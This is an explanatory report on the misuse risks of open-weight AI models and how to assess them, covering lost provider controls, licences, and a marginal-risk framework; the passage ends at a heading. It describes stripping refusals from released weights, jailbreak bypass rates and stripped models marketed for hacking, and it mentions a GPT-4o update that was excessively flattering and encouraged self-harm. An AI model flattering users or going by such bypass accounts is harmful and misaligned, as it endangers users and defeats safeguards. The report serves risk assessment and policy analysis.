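# Misuse Risks of Open Foundation Models and How to Assess Them

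## What does a developer hand over by publishing a model's weights?

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on a broad mass of text, images or other data, which people can adapt to many tasks. Chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on such models. Many of these models stay on the developer's own computers, and the public can use them only by sending requests over the internet. Other developers publish the model itself as a set of files that anyone can download. Since 2019 researchers, companies and governments have argued over whether publishing models this way gives too much help to people who mean harm, and the argument depends on what exactly the developer hands over.

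A developer who publishes a model's weights hands over mostly a very long list of numbers. During training, software repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit the examples it sees. Afterwards the weights hold whatever the model has learned. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights), according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Finding good values for so many numbers is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the product of that spending and pays only for the computers to run the model.

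Running a model means using its weights to calculate an output from an input. People who have the weights can run the model locally, meaning on their own machine. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of data to change its weights and behaviour. Customers of a developer's service don't have the weights, so they can't do either independently. They use an app, or write software that sends requests to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface). The developer receives every request and can refuse it or close the customer's account.

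### Open, closed and the steps between

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) calls a model open if its weights are widely available and closed if they are not. A model still counts as open if its developer keeps the training data and code secret, bars users below a certain age or forbids certain uses in the licence. The paper draws the line at the weights because a developer who publishes them gives up exclusive control over how people use the model, and many of the risks that worry critics stem from that loss of control.

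The two words cover a range of arrangements, which Bengio and colleagues set out roughly as follows.

| What the developer offers | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct use at all | Flamingo (Google) |
| An app | Use the model inside that app | Midjourney v7 |
| An API | Build other software on the model | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| An API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the developer's terms | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
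| Weights | Download, run and change the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and rework the whole project, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The first four rows are closed models and the last two are open. Releasing weights, data and code with no limits on use goes one step further and comes closest to what programmers mean by open source.

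People often call every downloadable model "open source", which overstates what they are getting. Open-source software comes with source code that anyone may read, change and pass on under a permissive licence. A comparable AI release would include the training code and enough information about the data for another team to repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition. Mozilla also describes a fuller release, in which a Swiss public consortium published its national model's weights, data and training code together.

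The weights matter most for misuse because they are all anyone needs to run or fine-tune a model. Withholding the training data can seriously hinder a scientist who wants to know why the model behaves as it does, but it hardly affects someone planning a crime. A licence does not physically stop anyone either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open models although the licence prohibited it.

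### Five properties of an open model

Kapoor and colleagues trace both the benefits and the risks of open models to five properties, of which broader access is the most obvious. On 23 October 2026, Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that the model was available only through Moonshot's own service. Twelve days later the weights went up on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and Moonshot could no longer control who used them. Skill and hardware still limit what people can do with the weights. A model that size will not fit on a home computer, but smaller ones will. In Mozilla's comparison, the best model for a single server scored ten points below the top of a general capability index, and the best for a single graphics chip was twenty-three points below.

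Open models are also easier to customise. Users can fine-tune them, prune them by removing parts, or store their numbers less precisely so that they run on cheaper machines. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Typhoon, a project that improved how well open models handle Thai. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning too, but they choose the methods and set the price. The freedom to customise an open model also lets users train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Closed models that customers can fine-tune have a version of this problem too, so the difference is one of degree.

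Publishing the weights also lets people run the model on their own devices. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a network connection, because the model runs on the phone. A hospital can likewise use a capable model on patients' records while keeping those records on its own computers.

The remaining two properties concern what the developer loses. First, it cannot withdraw access. In 2023, users shared copies of Meta's LLaMA language model over peer-to-peer networks, which have no central site that could remove the files. A platform such as Hugging Face can remove a model's page, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual users, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded. Second, the developer cannot correct a flaw for all users at once, as a closed developer can. It can only publish a better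 version and hope that people switch.

The developer also cannot monitor or moderate use. Suppose a company runs Ergo, an open model that Amazon released in December 2026, on its own servers. Amazon sees none of the requests and has no account to suspend. If the company instead rents the model from a specialist host, the host knows which model its customer is running, and Amazon could ask the host to watch for abuse. That works only if the host agrees and the customer doesn't go elsewhere. A developer would normally monitor a malicious customer's use and revoke its access, but it can do neither itself after publishing the weights.

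### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Developers worried about misuse from early on. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a series of four language models, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters. Fearing that propagandists would use them to produce disinformation in bulk, the company published the models one at a time, from smallest to largest, finishing in November. It found no evidence of misuse during that time. This is reassuring about GPT-2 but is little evidence about later models, because the largest GPT-2 has less than a thousandth of the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the more lasting effect of the staged release was to make people think about release and misuse together.

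In August 2022, the company Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, one of the first models widely available outside research that could turn a written description into a picture. Because users had the weights, they easily bypassed the filters Stability AI had added against sexual images. People were soon using modified versions to produce pornography, some of it depicting real people who had not consented.

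In March 2023 Meta let researchers download LLaMA's weights if they filled in a form and accepted a licence for non-commercial use. Somebody leaked the weights almost at once. Two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to object to how the company had handled the release. The episode is the main reason to doubt that a developer can give weights to a large but select group and stop them from spreading further.

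Later releases narrowed the gap between open and closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several tests. That August OpenAI released its first open language models since GPT-2. By August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter were open, and seven of those eight came from China. OpenRouter passes developers' requests on to many different models but carries only part of the world's traffic, so these figures reflect its customers' preferences rather than the whole market.

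### How far open models trail closed ones

At the start of December 2026, the strongest open model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the strongest from the United States is Amazon's Ergo. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi was 93 days behind and Ergo 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and the count goes up by one every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into its own index, found an average lag of four months for the best open models since January 2026.

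Open models do less well on other tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that they lag by roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. One likely reason for the difference is that public questions end up in training data, which raises a model's scores without making it more capable.

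In its launch announcement for Ergo, for example, Amazon (2026) reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 per cent on DeepSWE, a coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5, a leading closed model from Anthropic, scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon chose those tasks and has a rival model to promote (Ergo scored 65.4), which is reason for some caution about the exact numbers, but a swing that large is hard to explain by the choice of tasks alone.

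The lag also varies by skill, and Barry estimates it separately for hacking in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, three to ten months is a reasonable range. All of these estimates compare open models with publicly available closed ones. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, in which case open models are further behind the true frontier.

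### What openness is good for

The case for publishing weights is strong, and most of it has nothing to do with misuse. Researchers need the weights to study how a model works inside, and they can repeat an experiment years later because nobody can retire a model they have already downloaded. Auditors and journalists can look for faults that the developer missed. Organisations with confidential data can use a model without sending that data to another company. Small firms can build on a model they could not afford to train, which helps competition among makers of applications, though Kapoor and colleagues doubt that it will increase competition in chips and computing. Openness also spreads power over how models behave, since a closed developer decides alone what its model will and will not do, while anyone who adapts an open model can decide differently. Some of these benefits are only partial.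 Tracing a model's biases to their source requires the training data, which few developers release, and access to weights makes outside scrutiny possible without ensuring that anyone carries it out. Hard figures on the economic value are also scarce. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open models in particular and had to reason from the record of open-source software and open science.

### Misuse and accidents

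Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, such as when a fraudster uses one to write convincing fake letters from a bank. If a nurse asks a model about a dose and it makes one up, that is an accident, however serious the harm, because the nurse meant no harm and the model didn't work as intended. Bengio and colleagues call these two categories "malicious use" and "malfunctions".

The difference between accidents and deliberate misuse matters more for open models than for closed ones. Safeguards that a developer trains into the weights can prevent many accidents, since an honest user has no reason to remove them. But a fraudster does, and he can remove them when he has the weights on his own machine.

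Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often didn't detect the change. If such a user then publishes the altered copy, people with worse intentions can download a model whose safeguards are already weakened.

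## What changes when users cannot be screened and access cannot be withdrawn?

A closed developer can use several controls to limit misuse, nearly all of which depend on every request passing through its servers. Once the weights are public, people can run the model elsewhere, so some controls disappear and others pass to whichever company runs the model. How much this matters also depends on how well the controls worked, and they have never worked perfectly.

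### One attempt against a closed model

Suppose a criminal wants a model's help to break into a company's network and tries a closed service first. The developer may ask who he is. These identity checks, which banks call "know your customer", can range from asking for a working phone number to requiring proof that the customer is a registered business. Developers ask for little from users of ordinary chatbots, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register to use their models most capable of attacking computer systems.

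A developer can also limit a model to users it trusts. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which can build a complete cyberattack without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders given access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything comparable. The criminal would have had to steal a defender's login to use that model.

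So he opens an account for an ordinary model. His requests pass through filters, separate programs that check customers' messages and the model's replies for signs of danger. The model has also been trained to refuse many harmful requests. These trained refusals are the only control in the chain that is part of the weights, so someone who downloads the model gets none of the others.

A patient attacker can split the job into small requests that each look like routine programming. A filter that checks one request at a time will miss the pattern, so developers also monitor accounts across many sessions. If a customer's requests together amount to an attack, developers can close the account. If the customer found a wording that got past the filters, they can patch the weakness for every customer at once. If a model proves too dangerous to offer, they can withdraw it.

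The same criminal could instead download an open model, or rent time on one from a company that runs it for customers.

| Control | On the attacker's own machine | At a company that runs the open model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Gone | Possible, if the company bothers to ask |
| Access for trusted users only | Gone once anyone can download | Possible, but he can go elsewhere for the same weights |
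| Filters on requests and answers | He can leave them off | Possible; the company chooses what to block |
| Refusals trained into the weights | Present until someone removes them | Present if the company runs the original version |
| Monitoring across sessions | Gone | Possible, for that company's customers only |
| Account bans | No account to close | Possible; he can move to another company |
| Patches | Only if he installs them | Reach all its customers once the company installs them |
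| Withdrawal of the model | Impossible | The company can stop offering it; others may carry on |

Developers often publish filters alongside the weights, which can make an open release look better protected than it is. When the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI) announced its open model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it listed systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as well as training to reject malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen reported that critics said these safeguards become harder to enforce once the model is downloaded. This understates the problem for the screening and monitoring systems. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call external filters valuable to release but trivial for anyone with the model to disable. The filters mainly help prevent accidents, since honest users will probably leave them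 on.

The options are much better in the right-hand column of the table, which covers companies that run an open model for customers. Such a company sees its customers' requests and can use almost every control a closed developer has. But each company sees only its own customers, and customers can choose which company to use. The protection is therefore about as strong as it is at the least careful company offering a comparable model.

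Some companies use weaker safeguards as a selling point. A start-up now sells a version of GLM-5.3 that no longer refuses most requests, according to SUN MEDIA's Chinese-language report *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company markets it to security testers and to developers frustrated by refusals from mainstream models. It still blocks text about child sexual abuse and self-harm, so a host can keep some limits of its own even when it sells a model with most refusals removed. Its limit on offensive hacking differs from the one set by Z.ai, the model's developer.

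### A recall that worked and one that could not

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT. Outside testers found the new version excessively flattering, and it sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which made the faulty one unavailable without customers having to do anything.

Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, one of the open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. When they wrote, people were downloading it from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If testers had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked Hugging Face to take down the old one. That would have helped by making the old version harder to find, but it would not have changed the copies people already had.

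The GPT-4o fault was an accident, and users benefit from installing a fix for an accident even when it is voluntary. A fix that limits misuse matters most for attackers, who have the least reason to install it. If a developer discovers that a model is unexpectedly good at writing malicious code and publishes a version that is worse at it, honest users may well upgrade, but attackers will keep the old file.

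Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with Z.ai. It points out that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one. Waiting therefore keeps both options available. This is an argument for caution when the developer expects to learn something by waiting, for example during the two-week delay before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026). The argument is weaker if nobody plans to use the time.

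### Judging a model by what people can make of it later

Because a release is permanent, testing the model only as it is at release is not enough. People will later train the weights further and connect them to better tools, such as software that lets a model run programs and act on the results over many steps. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to assess an open model by the most that a well-resourced outsider could get out of it through fine-tuning. For a closed model, they would accept an assessment of the service as customers use it, with its filters and monitoring on.

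GLM-5.3 shows how much the answer can change with further training. Z.ai released its predecessor, GLM-5.2, as an open model on 16 June 2026. In July the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said that every improvement came from post-training, the later stages of training, on the same base model (noze, *GLM-5.3*, 2026).

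Anthropic then ran both versions on 100 tasks that required taking complete control of a real program. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 completed none and GLM-5.3 completed 4 per cent. That is close to the 6 per cent completed by Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

Anyone who correctly found in June that GLM-5.2 could not do these tasks would have been wrong to conclude that two more months of work could not get a model of the same origin to do them. However, Z.ai did that work itself, with its own methods, staff and computers, and few outsiders could have done the same with the June weights. The case shows that one company could make a large improvement in a summer, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement a criminal group or a small state could have achieved.

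Tools raise a similar problem even when nobody changes the weights. If a developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a user can still give the model a document that contains it. Tse and colleagues conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of skill than a closed one, because the developer cannot make adjustments after release.

Taken too far, this reasoning would rule out every release, because one can always imagine a better tool or further training. But by the time somebody builds a much better tool for a model released in 2026, newer open models will probably work better with it, and the old release will add little. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much more capable people could make the model before a better one replaces it. Replacement does not help with harms for which the old model is already good enough, such as writing convincing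 fake invoices.

### Four kinds of actor

Tse and colleagues sort people who might misuse an open model into at least four tiers, by skill and resources.

An open release reaches four tiers of users on the same day, while a closed service can try to admit some of them and keep out others. Ordinary users run the model with standard software, without changing its weights, and rely on tricks and tools that others have published. Skilled developers can use public methods to fine-tune or edit a model on a single server. Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build software that lets it carry out long tasks on its own. The top tier consists of well-resourced actors, who have expertise, private data, money and computers on the scale of an AI developer.

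The tiers seem reassuring because, under the framework, direct misuse of the most advanced open models is expected to come mainly from well-resourced groups. The largest models need expensive hardware, and retraining them takes expertise. Such groups are far fewer than ordinary users, and many of them would have found another way without these models.

But once a professional team removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, an ordinary user only has to download it, so it hardly matters to that user how much skill the removal took. Vonk reports that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200. If a thousand people download the modified copy, that comes to about $1.20 per person.

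To stop ordinary users of an open model, a safeguard inside the weights has to withstand the most skilled person willing to publish a copy without it, whereas in a closed service it only has to withstand the ordinary users themselves. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make removal burdensome. Raising the cost of removal from $1,200 to $1 million would be a large improvement, since most hobbyists would give up. It would not stop a government, but a government would have less reason to share the result.

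Removing a model's refusals makes it answer more questions, but doesn't add information to the model or make its user an expert. The user also needs hardware to run it. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, is far too big for an ordinary laptop, so a typical user needs a smaller model or a company that rents access to the large one. The start-up selling its version of GLM-5.3 is one such company, and its customers need only a subscription instead of their own hardware.

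### How common stripped copies are

Removing a model's safeguards used to require time and deep expertise, but a newer method has made it much easier. In May 2026, Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered with this method, up from about 600 in 2024, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026).

*Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), published in the newsletter *Transformer* in November, gives a somewhat broader count. It reports that in July the site hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that someone had removed the safeguards. The two totals count different labels, so the difference between them is a poor measure of growth between May and July. Different labels would less easily explain the tenfold rise since 2024.

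These figures count uploads, and one person may upload several versions of the same model. They don't measure how many people use the models or for what. Many users want a model stripped of its safeguards for ordinary reasons, such as writing violent fiction or testing their own network without being refused. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of the tools for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that the process only turns a model into "an answering machine". He is right that a stripped model is not evidence of a crime, but anyone who can search the web can now find a model whose trained refusals have been removed.

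Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. After they removed its safety restrictions, the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. They work for a competitor of Z.ai that has argued publicly for restricting such models, so independent tests would be welcome. But CAISI had already called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed", and hobbyists who remove models' safety restrictions report similar results. One claims that his altered GLM-5.3 refuses only 7.5 per cent of harmful requests.

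People also remove safeguards quickly. Within a week of the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, the same hobbyist was advertising an unrestricted version. Nobody seems to have independently tested how well it works, but a developer who expects safeguards to last for months after release should probably plan for them to last days.

### What Hugging Face removes and what it leaves

A site that distributes weights can't see how people use them after downloading them, but it can decide what to distribute. Hugging Face's rules restrict content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access" to computer systems and content intended to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas's copy of the *Hugging Face Content Policy* provides for immediate action against clear violations.

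The word "designed" is the difficulty, because someone who removes a model's refusals makes it more useful to attackers without necessarily designing it for them. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. It left up the same person's other models with refusals removed, including another version of GLM-5.3 that required users to accept some conditions first. Stokel-Walker also found models from other uploaders marketed for cyberattacks, including one that was claimed to have produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer when he asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

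This looks like a rule that the site applies to some labels after someone complains, though one removal is too little evidence to be sure. Either way, a rule against names is easy to evade, because an uploader can call the same file "unrestricted" instead of "offensive".

Even when one site enforces its rules consistently, the files it removes can reappear on another. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, changed its policy and deleted at least 50,000 models made to imitate real people. Somebody had kept copies, and about 5,000 of the models later appeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* (July 2025).

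Removal still has some effect. If only those 5,000 came back, nine out of ten did not reappear where reporters looked, although some may have moved to less visible sites. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip a model themselves, but that this is far from offering one to everybody. In the framework's terms, a site that removes stripped copies cuts the link between professional teams, who keep their copies, and ordinary users, who then have to know where else to look.

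### Whether a licence can do the work of screening

Developers who can't screen users can still tell them what not to do. Many licences forbid fraud, weapons work or sexual images of children, and these terms might replace some of the lost control. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such terms appear in the documents that accompanied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026.

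Of the 500 models, 425 (85.0 per cent) stated a licence, but only 106 (21.2 per cent) came with an acceptable use policy. Roughly four out of five of the most popular models were therefore distributed without stated rules against criminal use. Permissive licences, which were written for ordinary software and allow almost any use, covered 61.4 per cent. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3 under a permissive licence as well.

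Where a rule exists, it may not bind anyone. Chae and colleagues give several reasons.

- A court may find that a user never agreed to a policy that sits behind a link, especially if he had no reason to notice it. US courts have generally been sceptical of terms presented this way.
- Some developers combine a use policy with a permissive licence, and the licence may already have granted the rights that the policy tries to take back. Alibaba's Qwen models, 19.2 per cent of the sample, have a usage policy that neither their licences nor their accompanying documents mention.
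- Most of these licences rest on copyright. The law on whether anyone can hold copyright in a set of weights is unsettled, and the absence of a human author counts against it.
- A developer who can't see how people use a model will rarely learn that somebody has broken the terms.

Altered copies of a model make matters worse, because whoever uploads them may leave out the original restrictions. Tse and colleagues note that restrictions do not reliably carry over to these copies.

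Even if all these defects were fixed and every model had a clear and enforceable ban on fraud, a fraudster who already risks prison would not be much deterred by the chance that an AI company might sue him for breach of contract. Licences have more effect on people with something to lose. A hosting company with offices and a bank account may hesitate to rent out a model in breach of its terms, and a distribution site can cite the terms when it removes a file. So a licence can strengthen screening only where a company is doing it.

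### Closed controls leak too

The controls on closed services often fail, although this account has so far assumed that they work. The most familiar way around them is the jailbreak, a request that gets a model to answer what it should refuse. Both closed and open models are vulnerable to jailbreaks, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, and the attacker needs no access to the weights.

Some developers of closed models also sell fine-tuning as a service, which brings back part of the tampering problem. The customer submits examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them. Several of the studies usually cited to show that fine-tuning can undo safeguards used such services, according to a footnote in Casper and colleagues' paper. Tse and colleagues also say that these services can override a hosted model's safeguards. The developer can still inspect the examples and cut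 off the customer's access, so its control is weakened but not lost. Citing the studies that used these services as evidence against open models alone misuses them.

A banned customer can try to open a new account with another name, email address and payment card, and will probably succeed if the service checks nothing else. Strict identity checks would make this harder, but they would also put off many honest customers, which is one reason companies keep them for their most dangerous models.

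The relevant comparison is therefore between an open model and a closed service with imperfect controls. Fasano and colleagues found that the simple techniques that usually worked on GLM-5.3 did not work at all on the Claude models they tested with safeguards in place. This one comparison suggests that the better closed services do stop casual attackers. It is weaker evidence about attackers with months to spare, and no evidence about the weaker closed services, which a sensible attacker would try first.

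### What a ban achieves when there is an open alternative

Suppose 100 people want a closed model's help with the same kind of crime, and no open model is good enough to provide it. The service's controls stop 70 of them at the first attempt, but 20 of those later get help through jailbreaks or new accounts. The controls, including bans, have kept help from 50 of the 100 people.

Now a developer publishes a comparable open model. Of the 50 people who had been shut out, 40 find a copy with its safeguards removed that they can run, or a company willing to rent them one. The other 10 lack the money, patience or knowledge to do either. The release therefore raises the number of people who get help from 50 to 90. The closed developer puts as much effort into its controls as before, but they now keep help from only 10 people.

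The release would have added much less if the closed service had let more people through. If 90 of the 100 had already got through, an open model could have added 10 at most. The release would also have added less if the open model had been hard to run. If a second developer publishes a comparable model next month, it can only reach the 10 people who are left. This complicates the case for holding each developer responsible for the misuse of its own model, because the first release does most of the damage and every later developer can correctly say that its own release changes very little.

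Open models lag behind closed ones, so banning someone from a closed model only delays their access to similar capabilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading open models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Someone whom Anthropic banned from Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 could, by CAISI's estimate, have downloaded an open model with similar cyber skills about four months later, in June.

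Four months can matter a lot, because defenders can use them to repair the weaknesses that the new model finds. That was the reason for giving Claude Mythos Preview to defenders first. A ban can also interrupt a crime in progress and force the attacker to rebuild his work around an unfamiliar model. It may also leave the developer with a record of what the attacker was trying to do, which is useful even if the attacker resumes the following week.

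### Why incident counts mislead

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The company had also stopped attempts at cyberattacks and surveillance, according to ABC7's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (2026). Anthropic could publish these cases because the requests were on its own servers. If the same scientists had run an open model in their own laboratory, no outside company would have seen their requests.

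A simple count of reported cases would therefore make closed models look worse relative to open ones than they are. Suppose people misuse closed and open models equally often, 100 times each. Closed providers notice and publish 30 of their cases. Only 3 of the open cases become known, perhaps because the police seize a computer and find the model on it. The public record then shows ten times as much misuse of closed models. Nobody knows the real detection rates, so researchers can't simply correct for them.

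A closed provider often catches misuse before it succeeds, so its count includes attempts it stopped, while misuse of an open model usually comes to light only after somebody has been harmed. Companies also choose what to publish, and a company that wants to appear vigilant has a reason to describe the attempts it stopped.

The same problem affects arguments based on the absence of reported attacks. On 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It does so a little, because a flood of new attacks would have been noticeable even if investigators could not tell which model was behind them. But a month is short, successful intruders often stay hidden for longer, and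 a victim who finds malicious code on a server has no reliable way to tell which model wrote it.

By the end of the month, Lambert himself had reopened the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), after a wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities that people had begun to call "Black October". Those disclosures are also hard to interpret. Each one means that somebody found a weakness, but the finder may have been a defender who used a capable model and reported it properly. A rise in disclosures is therefore equally consistent with AI helping attackers and with AI helping people repair their software.

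Tse and colleagues suggest indirect ways to fill the gap. Abuse that closed providers see on their own services may indicate what people are doing with open models of similar capability. Researchers can watch which modified copies appear on public sites, and companies can share warnings about incidents. Each method has its own bias. For example, customers of a closed service know that someone may be watching, and the more careful criminals among them are the most likely to have left for a model they can run at home.

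## How does the six-step framework measure the risk that openness adds?

Reported incidents are a poor guide to how much harm an open release adds, so an assessment has to compare the world with the release to the world without it. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a way to do this in February 2024, while the US government was collecting evidence for a report on open models. They thought the debate had stalled because people were answering different questions. One researcher would show that a model could help a criminal, and another would reply that the criminal could already do the same thing with a search engine.

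The six-step framework comes from threat modelling, a procedure used in computer security. Before a company launches an online payment system, for example, its engineers write down who might attack it, what the attacker would have to do and which protections stand in the way, so that they can focus on attacks that could work. Kapoor and colleagues apply the same procedure to the release of a model, following the six steps for one kind of misuse at a time.

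### The threat, the existing risk and the existing defences

The first step is to identify the threat. The analyst names the kind of misuse and describes who would carry it out, how, and with what resources. A lone hacker and a government agency have very different skills and budgets, so the same release could matter a lot to one and hardly at all to the other. Without this step, analysts make claims that nobody can check. For example, "open models increase cyber risk" could refer to writing malicious software or to finding flaws in other people's software. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers often lump the two together, although each needs its own analysis.

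The second step is to estimate how much of this harm happens without open models. Criminals were sending emails that pretended to be from banks long before language models existed, so any estimate of what a model adds has to start from the harm they were already causing. Without this step, a demonstration that a model can write such an email looks like evidence of a new danger.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to quantify existing risk. The method starts from base rates, or how often something has happened in the past, and adds case studies, incident reports and expert judgement. It works better for fraud, which happens constantly, than for an engineered pandemic, which has no meaningful base rate.

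In the third step, the analyst lists the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as laws against distributing sexual images of children), and assesses how well they work. Email providers check where a message comes from as well as what it contains, so a well-written fake from a suspicious server may never reach its target. An analyst who leaves out the defences assumes that everything the model can produce gets through.

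### Marginal risk as a subtraction

The fourth step brings these together and asks for evidence of marginal risk, which is a difference between two quantities:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk under the baseline

Risk here means the expected harm over some period, such as a year. For many crimes, it is roughly the number of attempts times the share that succeed times the harm from each success. The added risk is the risk with the release minus the risk in the baseline, which is the situation the analyst compares the release with. Only one of the two situations ever happens, so at least one of the two risks is always an estimate.

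In this framework, "marginal" means additional, as it does in economics, and the additional risk may be very large. Some readers thought the word meant that the risks of open models were minor, so the term had to be explained.

One biosecurity study made a policy recommendation without this step. In October 2023, MIT researchers reported that people could use an open language model to get information that would help them make pandemic-causing pathogens, and concluded that the world needed to avoid the spread of model weights. But, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, the researchers had not compared the model's answers with what was already on the internet. When the research institute RAND and OpenAI made that comparison, neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet. Those results apply to the models of the time, and much better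 ones have come out since, but they still show that the original study alone could not support its recommendation.

Kapoor and colleagues also want any comparison with a closed model to count its safeguards as they really are, leaks included.

### One release against three baselines

The choice of baseline can change the answer enormously. In the following example, all the numbers are invented.

Criminals in some country make 100,000 attempts a year to get small firms to pay fake invoices. When a criminal writes everything himself, with only web search to help, 1 attempt in 100 succeeds. With a good language model, 2.5 in 100 succeed. A developer is about to publish such a model and expects criminals to then use a model in 80 per cent of attempts. Those 80,000 attempts would produce 2,000 successful frauds and the other 20,000 would produce 200, for a total of 2,200 a year.

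| Baseline | Attempts with a model's help | Frauds under the baseline | Frauds the release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 0% | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| A closed model with filters and bans | 40% | 1,600 | 600 |
| Open models already published | 75% | 2,125 | 75 |

The release and the 2,200 frauds that follow it are the same in every row. An opponent of the release could truthfully say that it adds 1,200 frauds a year, and the developer could truthfully say that it adds 75.

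The comparison with web search measures how much models of this quality add to the crime, whether open or closed. The comparison with a closed model isolates the effect of openness, so it matters most to a developer choosing between publishing the weights and selling access. The comparison with existing open models shows how much difference this developer's decision makes, given what other developers have already released. A good assessment would report all three, since each number is misleading without the others.

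Some published estimates measure only how much risk AI adds, without separating out the part due to openness. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates AI's added risk by modeling several kinds of attack, including phishing, first with no significant use of AI and then with every attacker using it fully. Estimating the risk that openness adds would require a third case, in which attackers have only closed models.

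*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends expressing differences in risk as absolute numbers, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. In the invented example, 75 extra frauds is an increase of about 3.5 per cent, which sounds small even for crimes where it would be disastrous.

### How developers choose a baseline

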